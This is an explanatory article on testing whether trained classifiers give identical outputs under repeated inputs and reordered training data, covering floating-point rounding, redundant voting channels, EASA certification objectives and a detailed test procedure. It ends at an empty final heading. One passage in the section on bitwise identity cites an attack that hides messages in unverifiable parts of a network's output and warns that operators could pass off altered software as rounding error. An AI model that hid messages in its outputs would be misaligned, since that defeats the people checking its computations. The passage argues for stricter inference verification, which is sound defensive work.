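# Testing trained neural networks for identical outputs under repeated inputs and reordered training data

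## The two tests and what they check

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Engineers who want to use one in a safety-critical system, where a failure can injure people, need evidence that it behaves repeatably. Two simple tests are meant to supply some of that evidence. The repeated-input test gives a trained network the same input many times and compares the outputs. The shuffled-order test retrains the network on the same data in a different order, with all else fixed, and compares the resulting networks.

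Hans Dermot Doran and Monika Ulrike Reif, engineers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, ran both tests on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. They reported a good result each time in *Examining redundancy in the context of safe machine learning* (2020). How much we can conclude from those results depends on what a trained network is, what "the same output" means, and how computers add numbers.

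### Training and inference

A trained classifier is a mathematical function. It takes an image as a list of numbers, usually the brightness of each pixel, and returns a list of numerical scores, one for each class. The program then picks the class with the highest score as the label. For example, a digit classifier returns ten scores, and if the score for "7" is the highest, the label is 7.

Layers of simple units called neurons do the work in between. Umuroglu, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *FINN*, a paper on running very compact networks on configurable chips, give the usual formula for one neuron:

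output = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here the a's are the outputs of the previous layer, the w's are the neuron's weights, b is a constant, and f is a fixed rule that turns the sum into the neuron's output. Even a modest network repeats this calculation many times. A digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons, for example, has about 2.9 million weights and constants.

Training produces the network's weights. The training program starts from random weights, drawn using a seed (a number that fixes a sequence of pseudo-random choices). It runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It then does the same with the next batch, starting from the weights left by the previous one, so the order of the data affects the final weights. When training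 ends, the engineers freeze the weights.

Inference applies those frozen weights to new inputs. Umuroglu and colleagues study only inference and assume the weights were "learned offline". In the formula above, the weights, the constant b and the rule f stay the same from one image to the next, and only the a's change.

In theory, the repeated-input test should pass every time, because a function with fixed weights has one value for each input. If it fails, either the computer evaluated the function differently on different occasions, or the program kept some state from one input that changed a later output. In the shuffled-order test, a new order of data produces a new sequence of shifts in the weights. Nothing in the training procedure forces two sequences to end at the same weights, so a pass would need explaining.

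### Three senses of "the same output"

Two runs can agree closely or loosely, and a test result means little until one knows which kind of agreement the testers looked for. Engineers who move a trained network onto an aircraft computer face a version of this problem, because they have to show that the copy on board still does what the original did. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, written at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, work through several degrees of agreement. Three of them matter for a classifier:

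- The scores are bitwise identical: each one is equal to its counterpart in every bit of the stored number. This is the strictest level.
- The scores agree within a tolerance: for each class, the two scores differ by no more than some margin ε.
- The label is the same: the highest score falls on the same class both times, whatever the scores themselves are.

Valot and colleagues derive the tolerance from the error that the designers can accept. If the outputs may deviate from the truth by at most R, and the trained network's largest deviation on the test data is L, then the copy's outputs may differ from the original's by at most R − L. When L equals R, the tolerance is zero and the copy's outputs must match the original's exactly.

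If two runs give bitwise identical scores, they also agree within any tolerance and give the same label. Agreement within a tolerance ε doesn't guarantee the same label. If two classes score 4.02 and 4.00 and the tolerance is 0.05, a permitted deviation can put the second class ahead. The label is safe only if the leading score is ahead by more than 2ε, since the leader can lose at most ε and the runner-up can gain at most ε. Matching labels don't guarantee similar scores either, since a network can pick "7" by a wide margin in one run and a narrow margin in the next.

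A test that compares labels can pass even when a test that compares scores bit by bit fails. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran one small image classifier on a single Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and changed only the software component that carries out the arithmetic. For all 1,000 test images, the scores differed in at least one bit but the label stayed the same. On average, the scores from the two versions agreed in about 15 of the 23 bits that hold a number's digits.

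Neither tester would be wrong. If the rest of the system uses only the label, the drift in the scores is harmless as long as no label changes. But some systems pass the scores to another component, such as a monitor that raises an alarm when the network's confidence drops, and Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra point out that the drift affects any such component.

### Why the order of addition matters

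The same weights and the same image can give different scores, mainly because computers usually store numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, and round after nearly every operation. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary computer that keeps one significant digit. It stores whole numbers up to 10 exactly and rounds anything between 10 and 100 to the nearest ten, so its result for 7 + 4 − 5 depends on how the terms are grouped. If it adds 7 and 4 first, it gets 11, rounds that to 10, and subtracts 5 to get 5. If it works out 4 − 5 first, it gets −1 and adds that to 7 to get 6, which is correct. Real computers keep far more digits, so the discrepancy usually affects only the last few, but it can build up because a single neuron may add hundreds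 or thousands of products and a network has many layers.

A program that adds numbers one at a time in a fixed order makes the same rounding errors on every run and gets the same answer, as *Mojo* (2026), a paper on computing for financial firms, explains. If the order changes, the answer can change too. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most networks train and many run, add in parallel. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building a language model whose training outsiders can check step by step, reports that a GPU may split one long sum across thousands of lanes and then combine the partial results in a pattern that depends on the hardware.

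Schlögl and colleagues distinguish two properties of inference. It is deterministic if the same model and input always give the same output on the same platform, and consistent if they give the same output on every platform. They define a platform by its hardware alone (the processor's design, number of cores and memory size). But a change of software can also alter the scores, as it did on the Raspberry Pi, so it makes sense to count software as part of the platform. A network can be deterministic on each of two machines and still give different scores on the two. The repeated-input test runs on one machine, so it can check determinism but not consistency.

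Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem because whole numbers add up exactly in any order, as long as the running total fits in the space reserved for it. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted their classifier to 8-bit whole numbers, its outputs became identical to the last bit across all five combinations of device and software they tried. The networks in Doran and Reif's experiment go further in the same direction.

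### The experiment of Doran and Reif

Doran and Reif took their binary networks from FINN, the framework that Umuroglu and colleagues developed at the chip maker Xilinx and partner universities. In the fully binary layers, each weight and each neuron's output is either +1 or −1. Multiplying two such values takes a single logic gate, and adding up the products amounts to counting the set bits, which gives the same result in any order. The neuron then compares the count with a threshold fixed during training.

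Two of the framework's several designs matter here. LFC has three layers of 1,024 neurons and returns ten bits, of which only the one for the chosen digit is set, so it effectively outputs a label and no scores. CNV is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and it returns ten scores of 16 bits each. *BNN PYNQ*, a public software package, supplies both for the PYNQ, a small development board with a configurable chip. The package stores the scripts that train the networks in separate folders from the finished weights that the board loads for inference.

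The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the repeated-input test, Doran and Reif presented one image 10,000 times and compared the scores for all the classes. Each class's score was the same every time, a property they call "static reproducibility". The comparison of scores applies only to CNV, since LFC outputs only a label. CNV's scores are 16-bit values, so equal scores are bitwise identical.

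This clean pass is roughly what one should expect. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* mentions the PYNQ board only in connection with classification times, but the 10,000 presentations probably ran on it too. If so, the test used a network built almost entirely on counting, on a chip laid out for that one network. Few set-ups give rounding less chance to change the output. The pass is good evidence about this network on this board, but weak evidence about a floating-point network on a GPU, where the order of addition can vary.

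Doran and Reif caution that the test does not verify the absence of "internal states". Even if a network gives the same answer to one repeated image ten thousand times, it may still carry something over from one input to the next.

For the shuffled-order test, they retrained on a cluster of GPUs with the training data in a different order and reported no effect on the output. This result is much harder to assess because they give no table, no number of retraining runs and no measure for comparing the networks, so a reader cannot tell which "output" stayed the same.

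The claim can be read in three ways. If it means that the retrained network gave bitwise identical scores, it would be remarkable. Training uses floating point even when the finished network is binary, because the weight changes are too small to record in single bits, and Donaghy and colleagues found that to replay a training run exactly they had to feed in the same data in the same order. If it means that a few test images kept their labels, it is easy to believe but doesn't establish much. It could also mean that overall accuracy held steady, but two networks can have the same accuracy and still label images differently. Umuroglu and colleagues report 98.4% accuracy for LFC on the digits. Two networks with that accuracy each get 160 out of 10,000 test images wrong, and if they have no errors in common, they give different labels to 320 images.

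The finding also might not hold for other networks. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit in the starting weights led to vastly different trained models. Reordering the training data is a far larger change than altering one bit.

Doran and Reif presented the paper at an industry forum on safety in June 2020, with peer review of the abstract only. It was a first look at "naïve" forms of redundancy (running several classifiers side by side and letting them vote), and the two reproducibility tests were a preliminary to that. Their limits therefore don't make the paper careless, but anyone basing a safety argument on the tests has to demand more of them than Doran and Reif did.

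A certifier first needs to establish why a network should be repeatable, and at which of the three levels. For the repeated-input test, they need to know how many different images to present, and how many times, before a pass is meaningful. They also need to know what makes the test fail on other hardware and whether a network that keeps hidden state could still pass. For the shuffled-order test, they have to decide what to compare, how many times to retrain and how much difference to accept. It is not yet known whether other networks, retrained on reordered data, would come out as unchanged as Doran and Reif's apparently did.

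## Why certification asks for repeatable networks

Standards for conventional aircraft software assume that engineers can specify a program's behaviour in advance and confirm it with tests that give the same result every time. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data instead, so engineers have no full specification to check it against. Certifiers have to rely more on measurements of the finished network, which are useful only if the network behaves in service as it did during measurement.

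Engineers often measure a classifier's error rate on a workstation or server and then install it on other hardware. Suppose the classifier mislabels 42 of 10,000 test images on the workstation. If the installed copy labels five of those 10,000 images differently, it could make from 37 to 47 errors, and the engineers won't know the exact number unless they repeat the test on the installed hardware.

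Accident investigators need repeatability too. They would rerun the network on the recorded image and check whether they get the label that the system acted on. If they get another label, the cause could be a hardware fault, a bad recording or ordinary rounding, and they have no easy way to tell which. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a paper on checking what a monitored AI server has computed, gives some reason for optimism, even for networks that use floating point. It concludes that modern inference programs are deterministic, so a checker who knows certain facts about the hardware and software can reproduce the numbers inside the network bit for bit. A system designed for investigations should therefore log those facts along with the image. The rounding errors can also serve as evidence, because they form a "fingerprint" of the hardware and software.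 If a replay doesn't match, the system may have been running a different software version from the certified one.

Repeatability also matters for redundancy, which was the real subject of Doran and Reif's paper.

### Two-out-of-two voting with identical networks

Safety engineers often run two channels side by side and act only when both agree. With a classifier, this arrangement works as follows:

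1. The system sends the same image to both channels.
2. Each channel runs its own copy of the network on its own hardware and produces an output.
3. A simple component called the voter compares the two outputs.
4. If they match, the voter passes the result on. If they differ, it withholds the result, and the system falls back to a safe state, such as stopping the machine.

If both channels run the same network, a mismatch should mean that the hardware in one of them has failed. For example, a stray particle might have flipped a bit in memory, which engineers call a single event upset. But this holds only if two healthy channels always match. If hardware faults corrupted one image in a billion and rounding caused a harmless mismatch on one image in a million, the voter would raise about a thousand false alarms for every real fault. The machine would keep stopping unnecessarily.

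In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif call reproducibility a "minimum expectation" for this arrangement and consider it trivial to demonstrate. They skip the experiment with two identical networks because they expect it to reveal only random hardware errors. Their argument therefore relies on the repeated-input test in place of that experiment.

The repeated-input test is a rather weak substitute for a voter's check, because it compares a network with itself on one image, whereas a voter compares the outputs of two pieces of hardware on every incoming image. The gap is probably small for FINN's binary networks but could be much wider for floating-point ones. Designers sometimes choose different processors for the two channels so that they don't share a design flaw. The outputs must then be consistent across processors as well as deterministic on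 each.

Designers can loosen the voter's check by comparing only the labels, or by accepting scores that differ by less than some tolerance. That removes the harmless mismatches, but the voter will also miss some faults. If a flipped bit in a stored weight shifts a score by less than the tolerance, the voter won't detect it. The label may be right this time, but the damaged weight stays in memory and could change the label of a later image.

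A cheaper design uses one channel and runs the network twice on each image. Doran and Reif call this temporal redundancy but report no experiment on it. It is in effect a repeated-input test with two presentations, run continuously in service. It can catch a passing fault that affects only one run, but not a permanent fault, which would corrupt both runs in the same way.

The shuffled-order test is relevant here only if the engineers train the network in each channel separately instead of loading both channels from the same file of weights.

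Voting between identical networks also can't catch errors that the copies share, and better repeatability doesn't change this. If the network produces a wrong output for an image, both copies produce the same wrong output, and the voter accepts it.

### Voting between different networks

Designers can put a different network in each channel to catch the network's own mistakes. Doran and Reif tried this with several versions of LFC and CNV that use different numbers of bits for weights and neuron outputs. "W1A2", for instance, means one-bit weights and two-bit outputs.

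A single classifier cannot output "don't know", so it gives every image one of the ten labels, and Doran and Reif count each wrong label as a dangerous failure. A system of two networks can also be undecided, which happens when their labels differ. The table gives the results for four of the pairs on the 10,000 test images.

| Pair | Correct alone | Both correct | Same wrong label | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
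| CNV W1A1 and CNV W1A2 | 99.58%, 99.51% | 99.33% | 0.21% | 0.46% |
| CNV W1A1 and CNV W2A2 | 99.58%, 99.61% | 99.46% | 0.24% | 0.30% |
| LFC W1A1 and LFC W1A2 | 98.40%, 98.49% | 98.15% | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| LFC W1A1 and CNV W1A1 | 98.40%, 99.58% | 98.23% | 0.19% | 1.58% |

The two CNV networks in the first row each recognized some images that the other missed. Both were correct on the same 99.33% of the images. Doran and Reif had expected, naively by their own account, that the better network in a pair would recognize everything the weaker one did, which would have made this figure 99.51%.

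The percentages imply that CNV W1A1 alone was right on 25 images and CNV W1A2 alone on 18. On 3 more images, both were wrong but chose different labels, making 46 undecided cases in total. On another 21 images, both chose the same wrong label, so the voter would have output that label.

The vote cut undetected errors from 42, for CNV W1A1 alone, to 21. This is a useful gain, but far smaller than two independent channels should give. If the networks' errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.2 images in 10,000 (0.42% of 0.49%). They were both wrong on 24, more than a hundred times as many, probably because some handwritten digits are hard for any network trained on the same examples.

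Pairing two quite different designs changes the balance between shared errors and undecided images. LFC W1A1 and CNV W1A1 gave the same wrong label on only 19 images but were undecided on 158, mostly because LFC is the weaker network. Whether that balance is acceptable depends on the consequences of stopping the system.

With different networks, a mismatch is also no longer a sign of broken hardware. The two CNV networks disagreed on 46 of 10,000 images with no fault in either channel, so a hardware fault that occurs once in a billion images would be indistinguishable from these ordinary disagreements. Identical networks are therefore better for finding hardware faults, although different networks can reveal some of the networks' own errors. Two networks that differed only in the order of their training data would have to count as different unless retraining left the outputs unchanged.

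Doran and Reif also tried adding the two networks' scores for each class and choosing the class with the highest total. For the first pair, this gave 99.63% correct, better than either network alone. But it makes the safety problem worse because the method never returns "undecided", so the remaining 0.37% are all undetected errors, compared with 0.21% when the networks voted on labels.

In a variation, they trained two networks of the same design on 30,000 images each. For CNV W1A1, the two networks scored 99.42% and 99.56% alone and 99.57% together, almost the same as one network trained on all 60,000. They considered this approach promising. However, adding networks' scores demands more of the hardware than voting on labels, because small differences in the scores can alter the result when the totals are close.

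### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations for machine learning in its Concept Paper, now at Issue 02. The paper covers applications that assist people (Level 1) and applications that work in a team with them (Level 2). It isn't law, and EASA says it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but the agency can invoke it in individual certification projects.

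The guidance consists of numbered objectives that an applicant should meet. Most are followed by an "anticipated means of compliance", which is EASA's suggestion for how to meet the objective. Objectives with the prefix LM concern the learning process, and those with the prefix IMP concern implementing the trained network on its final hardware. Several objectives deal with some form of repeatability.

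For supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples, EASA's LM-07-SL says the applicant "should provide evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process". The suggested means of compliance address the trade-off between bias and variance, although the requirement sounds like a request for the evidence the shuffled-order test offers. Bias is the error a model makes because it is too simple for the task. Variance is how much the trained model would change if it had learned from a different sample of data. EASA wants a type of model complex enough to keep bias low, but not so complex that high variance harms reproducibility.

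To estimate the variance, EASA suggests methods such as k-fold sampling and bootstrapping. In k-fold sampling, engineers split the data into k parts and train k times, leaving out a different part each time. In bootstrapping, they train on random resamples of the data. Both methods change which examples the network learns from, while the shuffled-order test changes only the order of the examples, so it can supplement these methods but can't replace them.

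None of this requires two training runs to produce the same weights. A team could get bitwise identical weights by replaying a training run with the seed, the data order and everything else fixed. This narrow kind of reproducibility would be useful for an audit, but it would leave the variance unmeasured. When the applicant later verifies the chosen model under LM-08, the suggested measures of bias and variance are the mean and the statistical variance of the error on the training data. Two networks can match on these figures, as they can on overall accuracy, and still differ.

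Under **LM-11**, which covers the stability of the learning algorithm, the applicant should analyse how much incidental changes during development affect the result of training. EASA names replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors in the training data. It says applicants may also consider other sources, "such as random initialisation of the model, optimisation methods or hyperparameter tuning" (hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the size of each change to the weights).

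EASA's list of sources of instability does not include the order of the training data. The list is open-ended, and data order arguably belongs under optimization methods, because the training program works through the examples in sequence. Still, an applicant who tested only shuffled orders would leave out the sources that EASA does name. A network could be insensitive to the order of its training data and still depend heavily on its random starting weights or on a few mislabelled examples.

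Under objective LM-12, EASA asks whether the trained model stays stable when its input fluctuates slightly, as it does when a sensor is noisy. This differs from the repeated-input test, which uses exactly the same input each time. The applicant should check stability across the whole operational design domain (the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work), including unusual and borderline cases.

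The repeated-input test is the special case in which the input doesn't fluctuate. It is worth running first, because if the output changes when the input stays the same, nobody can tell how much of a later change is due to input noise. It does little to satisfy LM-12, though, and an experiment in which Doran and Reif rotated images comes closer. When they turned a correctly recognized "8" by up to 10 degrees either way, the network generally still recognized it. They also took the 11 images of an "8" that the network misread and turned each through a full circle in one-degree steps. At around 340 degrees, which is the same as a 20-degree turn in the opposite direction, the network recognized 10 of the 11. The network may have given the same answer every time for the same image, even though a modest tilt could change that answer.

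After training, engineers convert the network for the hardware that will run it. Under IMP-01, EASA asks them to state in advance the tolerances for comparing the converted network's outputs with the original's. The means of compliance for IMP-04 let them change the arithmetic, for instance to a fixed-point format, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point. They must confirm that the network's behaviour will stay the same within those tolerances. Under IMP-06, they list the properties that the conversion should preserve and verify that it has not "adversely altered" them.

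A change of number format will usually alter some bits of the scores, so bitwise identical scores can't be the general standard here. EASA leaves the applicant to propose and defend a tolerance. One way to do that is to derive the tolerance from the largest error the designers can accept, as Valot and colleagues do.

Under EASA's objective IMP-07, the applicant should identify how the hardware and software used for training differ from those used to verify the final network, and assess whether the differences could affect the network's behaviour. EASA gives mathematical libraries and machine-learning frameworks as examples. The objective doesn't apply if the applicant carries out the complete verification on the target platform.

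That exception shows how much repeatability aviation certification needs. If engineers do all their testing on the hardware that will fly, the network has to be deterministic only on that hardware, and a laboratory server can give slightly different scores. Agreement across platforms matters when engineers want to use results from one platform as evidence about another, as many will, because testing on a server is quicker and cheaper.

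Under IMP-05, EASA mostly relies on existing guidance for the hardware itself. That guidance already covers field-programmable gate arrays, the type of configurable chip on the PYNQ board that Doran and Reif used to run their networks. EASA says it doesn't account for GPUs and other AI accelerators, because of features such as "very complex interference mechanisms or non-deterministic pipelining", and that these chips will need guidance of their own. Part of the concern may be timing, since pipelining governs when a chip carries out each step and a late answer can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

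### Rules still in progress

EASA knew it lacked settled methods for some of these objectives, so it started a research project called MLEAP to look for practical ones. Airbus Protect and the French organizations LNE and Numalis carried out the work. EASA lists three technical topics for the project: the robustness and stability of algorithms and models, the quality of data sets, and the ability to generalize to new data. The partners tried their methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection for maintenance, and delivered their final report in May 2024.

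The Concept Paper also feeds into formal rulemaking. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 in November 2025, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The notice covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt this general framework to the separate fields of aviation, and its outline of the task includes rules for aerodromes, ground equipment and drone airspace. The Concept Paper's objectives give applicants a guide to what is coming, but the exact requirements will be those in the text that EASA finally adopts.

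Industry is writing its own standard in parallel. SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are producing it together, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Their joint committee has existed since 2019. By the summer of 2025 it had finished its seventh draft, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification*. EUROCAE then invited comments until mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That August, the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to its slides for a meeting with the US aviation regulator (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The target date for a companion volume of supporting information is June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's list of documents.

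### Is bitwise identity the right criterion?

One could go much further than EASA and claim that an AI system is trustworthy if and only if it has platform-independent determinism, meaning that it gives bitwise identical outputs on every platform. The claim is attractive because it would replace a long list of objectives with a single automated test.

The best argument that bitwise identity is necessary comes from security. If a checker accepts any output within a tolerance, a dishonest operator can alter outputs within that tolerance undetected. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* cites an attack, described by Rinberg and colleagues, that hides messages in the parts of a network's output that nobody can verify. It also warns that operators could pass off the effects of modified software as rounding errors, an excuse that fails if the checker requires identical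 bits.

In the same paper, however, the checkers reach bit-for-bit agreement without requiring all hardware to produce the same numbers, which undermines the claim that every platform must agree. The checkers account for how the original platform rounds, so it is enough for that platform to be deterministic and for its hardware and software to be known.

A test can also avoid both requiring identical bits and accepting a loose tolerance by basing its tolerance on measured differences between devices. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, describes systems where one party publishes a result and others can dispute it by running the computation again. Such disputes are hard to settle if two honest parties can get different results. The survey describes a system called TAO, in which engineers measure how much the results of each basic operation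 vary between devices and predict that variation statistically. A checker can then set the tolerance close to the normal differences between devices. An attacker can still alter the result within this tolerance, but by much less than a loose tolerance would allow. A justified tolerance seems adequate for an aircraft system if its designers control both the hardware and the software and are mainly concerned with accidental faults rather than attacks.

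A network with bitwise identical outputs can still need a tolerance. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that runs networks entirely in whole numbers. When it divided one large language model among several machines, the result was bitwise identical to a single-machine run through all 46 layers. But the whole-number version matches the original floating-point network only within a declared tolerance. Engineers who trained and tested the original would still have to argue that the difference is harmless, the kind of argument EASA asks for under IMP-01 and IMP-06. Exact reproducibility also depends on processing the inputs on a fixed schedule. In one check, a different schedule changed the whole-number results, although the network's final choices stayed the same.

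The claim that bitwise identity is sufficient is much weaker. A program that labels every image "7" gives bitwise identical outputs on every platform. It would pass the repeated-input test, and retraining it on reordered data would change nothing, but it would mislabel roughly nine digits in ten. CNV W1A1, which misread 42 digits, is a less artificial example. If it is perfectly repeatable, it will misread the same 42 every time, on every board.

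Repeatability can show that a network will keep doing what it did in the tests, but not that this behaviour is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. If so, two narrow tests of repeatability can hardly be enough. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) summarizes the European guidelines on trustworthy AI as requiring a system to be lawful, ethical and robust. Identical outputs contribute at most to robustness.

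*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* finds that the performance of deep-learning models often varies widely when random details of the implementation change, with some results far from the average. It recommends that developers report this spread as well as the mean. A team that fixes every random choice will get the same network each time it repeats the training and may conclude that the process is stable, but it won't know how stable until it has to retrain on new data.

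## How to run the repeated-input test

The test in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* needed only one image and a loop that presented it 10,000 times. A test meant to support a safety argument takes more preparation, because its results are of little use unless the testers can trace the cause of a mismatch and know which conditions they varied to get a pass.

### The procedure

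1. Freeze the model. Save the weights to a file and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if even one bit of the file changes. Check the hash at the start of every session. If the inference program converts the weights as it loads them, hash the converted version too.

2. Record the platform. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, a paper on making a language model's output repeatable, list what to fix: the hardware, the software versions, the number format, the permitted low-level routines and the batch size, among others. Default settings belong in the record as well. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, compared trained networks with copies converted for other inference programs. One program's default settings let the chip use a less precise format for 32-bit networks, which changed 9 of one network's 7,854 labels.

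3. Switch off training-time behaviour. During training, some networks set randomly chosen neuron outputs to zero (dropout) or rescale values using averages over the current batch (batch normalization). Most frameworks have an evaluation mode that stops both. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, use it along with fixed weights and fixed input shapes in their repeatable demonstration. Leave every other setting as it will be in service.

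4. Choose the inputs and store them as decoded numbers. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), researchers ran one network on five phones with the same JPEG photographs. Two phones agreed exactly with each other but not with the other three. The differences vanished with PNG files, so the researchers suspected the phones' JPEG decoders. A tester who stores the pixel values after decoding keeps this problem out of the test.

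5. Choose the level of comparison (bits, tolerance or label) and write down the pass criteria before the first run.

6. Run the test and store every output as raw bytes, together with the session, batch size and position that produced it. Scores printed as decimal text may hide differences in the last bits.

7. Hash each output and compare it with the hash from a reference run. Ordinary numerical comparison isn't equivalent. It treats +0 and −0 as equal although their bits differ, and it treats "not a number", the code for an invalid result, as unequal to itself.

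8. Investigate any mismatch. Check the hashes of the input and the weights, then the recorded settings, and then repeat the run under the same conditions. If the cause is still unclear, compare the two runs layer by layer to find where they first differ. Schlögl and colleagues did this, and they also confirmed that reading out the intermediate results did not alter the pattern of differences. A mismatch that disappears on the second attempt still counts as a failure.

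### Which inputs to use

A network may choose the label for one image by a large margin and for another by a tiny one. Almost no rounding error will change the label with the large margin, so testers who use only that image won't learn whether rounding changes the other label. They therefore need many images, chosen in two ways.

The larger group should be a random sample of the images the network will receive in use, because only a random sample supports a statistical claim about other images.

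The smaller group should lie near a decision boundary, where the two highest scores are almost equal. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025), researchers placed points on the boundary of a very simple classifier, moved them away in tiny steps, and tried every possible order of addition. Some labels changed near the boundary, but none changed beyond a distance of about 2.4 billionths. A random sample is unlikely to contain an image that close, so testers can make one by blending a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8 and adjusting the mix until the two scores almost meet.

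Natural images with small margins are useful too. Rane compared the 200 images on which the original network's two leading classes were closest with 200 random ones. One conversion to 8-bit numbers changed 51 labels in the low-margin set and 10 in the random set. Of the 40 converted image classifiers that changed at least 0.5% of labels on the full test set, the low-margin set exposed all and the random set 95%. Rane tested changes of software and number format, which usually affect outputs more than repeating a run does, but the same logic applies. Random images are still necessary because the conversions that badly damaged a network also changed labels it had given with confidence.

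An image with tied top scores has a margin of zero, so the program needs a rule for choosing its label. In Doran and Reif's system, the tie went to the earlier digit. If "3" and "8" tie, the label is 3, but if the score for "8" rises by a single bit, the label becomes 8. Ties are also a good way to check whether two versions of the software use the same rule. Doran and Reif found no ties on the test set for CNV networks trained on all 60,000 images. For networks trained on 1,000 images, they found between three and eight ties, depending on the design.

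### Which outputs to compare

Testers should record the exact bits of each score, even if the requirement concerns only labels, because labels can match when scores differ, as happened in the Raspberry Pi experiment.

Comparing only labels can also hide which change affects the outputs more. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and ran them under different serving conditions. For one type of classifier, moving to a different processor and number format changed the same share of labels as grouping the texts into large batches of varying length, but the batching moved the raw scores several times as far on average.

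Comparing overall accuracy misses even more changes. One of Rane's converted networks corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, even though about 4% of its labels had changed.

With a label-only network such as LFC, testers can compare scores only if they read values from inside the chip.

### Which conditions to vary

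Qi and colleagues distinguish repeat variation, which appears when nothing has changed between runs, from configuration variation, which appears when something such as the batch size has changed. Configuration variation can appear even if each configuration is perfectly repeatable on its own. Running one image in a loop can detect only the repeat variation that occurs within a session.

| Condition | How to vary it | What a mismatch can reveal |
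|---|---|---|
| Repeats within a session | Present each image several times without restarting | An order of addition that changes between runs, or state left by earlier inputs |
| Fresh sessions | Shut the program down and start it again | Choices that the software makes once, at start-up |
| Batch size | Use every size that can occur in service | Routines that depend on the size of the batch |
| Position in the batch | Move the image through every place | An order of addition that depends on the place |
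| Other images in the batch | Replace them and keep the size fixed | Calculations that the whole batch shares |
| Processor load | Run other programs during start-up and inference | Choices that depend on timing |
| Device | Try a second unit, then other models | A faulty unit, or chips that calculate differently |
| Driver and library version | Update one at a time | Routines that the update replaced |

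Testers should change one condition at a time, as Kasa and colleagues did. The researchers also repeated runs without changing anything and got bitwise identical scores on every configuration they tried, so they could attribute any later difference to the setting they had changed.

Batch size needs the most care, because a test at a single size can be misleading. In *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026), two versions of a language model's software gave the same output on every repetition at each fixed batch size, but about 39% of outputs differed between larger batches and a batch of one. Testing only the largest size can also miss differences. In one experiment from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt in a batch of 8 gave a different answer from the same prompt alone, while batches of 32 and 128 gave the original answer. *Bit-Exact AI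 Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* also reports groups of batch sizes that produce identical outputs.

These examples come from language models, which feed each output back in as input and so magnify small differences, whereas a classifier makes a single pass. In 226,104 comparisons at full precision, Kasa and colleagues found that changing the batch shape never changed a label and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. In a 16-bit format, however, one prediction's probability moved by 56.7 percentage points. Results from one number format therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

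The sources disagree about whether an input's position in a batch affects its output. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists standard matrix multiplication on Nvidia GPUs as unaffected by position when the batch size is fixed. Kasa and colleagues moved a text to another position in the batch on their GPU and saw its scores shift by about 0.00001, though its label stayed the same. The effect may depend on the chip, the library or the shape of the batch, so testers should check for it on their own system.

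Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, treat batch size, a sample's position in the batch, and the other samples in it as one property, batch invariance. Their test runs a sample in a baseline batch, runs it again in larger batches, and compares the outputs bit for bit. They confirmed violations in 19 of 83 published GPU routines written by AI agents. Their program stops at the first mismatch, which rejects bad code quickly. A safety team should let the test finish, because the pattern of mismatches helps identify the cause.

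The timing of processor load matters because GPU software may choose its routines by comparing their speeds at start-up. A load that begins after the first image may come too late to affect that choice. Schlögl and colleagues kept other load constant in their experiments, so they didn't measure how large this effect is.

Changing the device or software version may not affect the outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that an update to Nvidia's software didn't change the results on one GPU, because it contained no new routines for that chip. The team has to rerun the test to find out whether a change matters, since a version number doesn't show which routines changed.

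### How much a clean result proves

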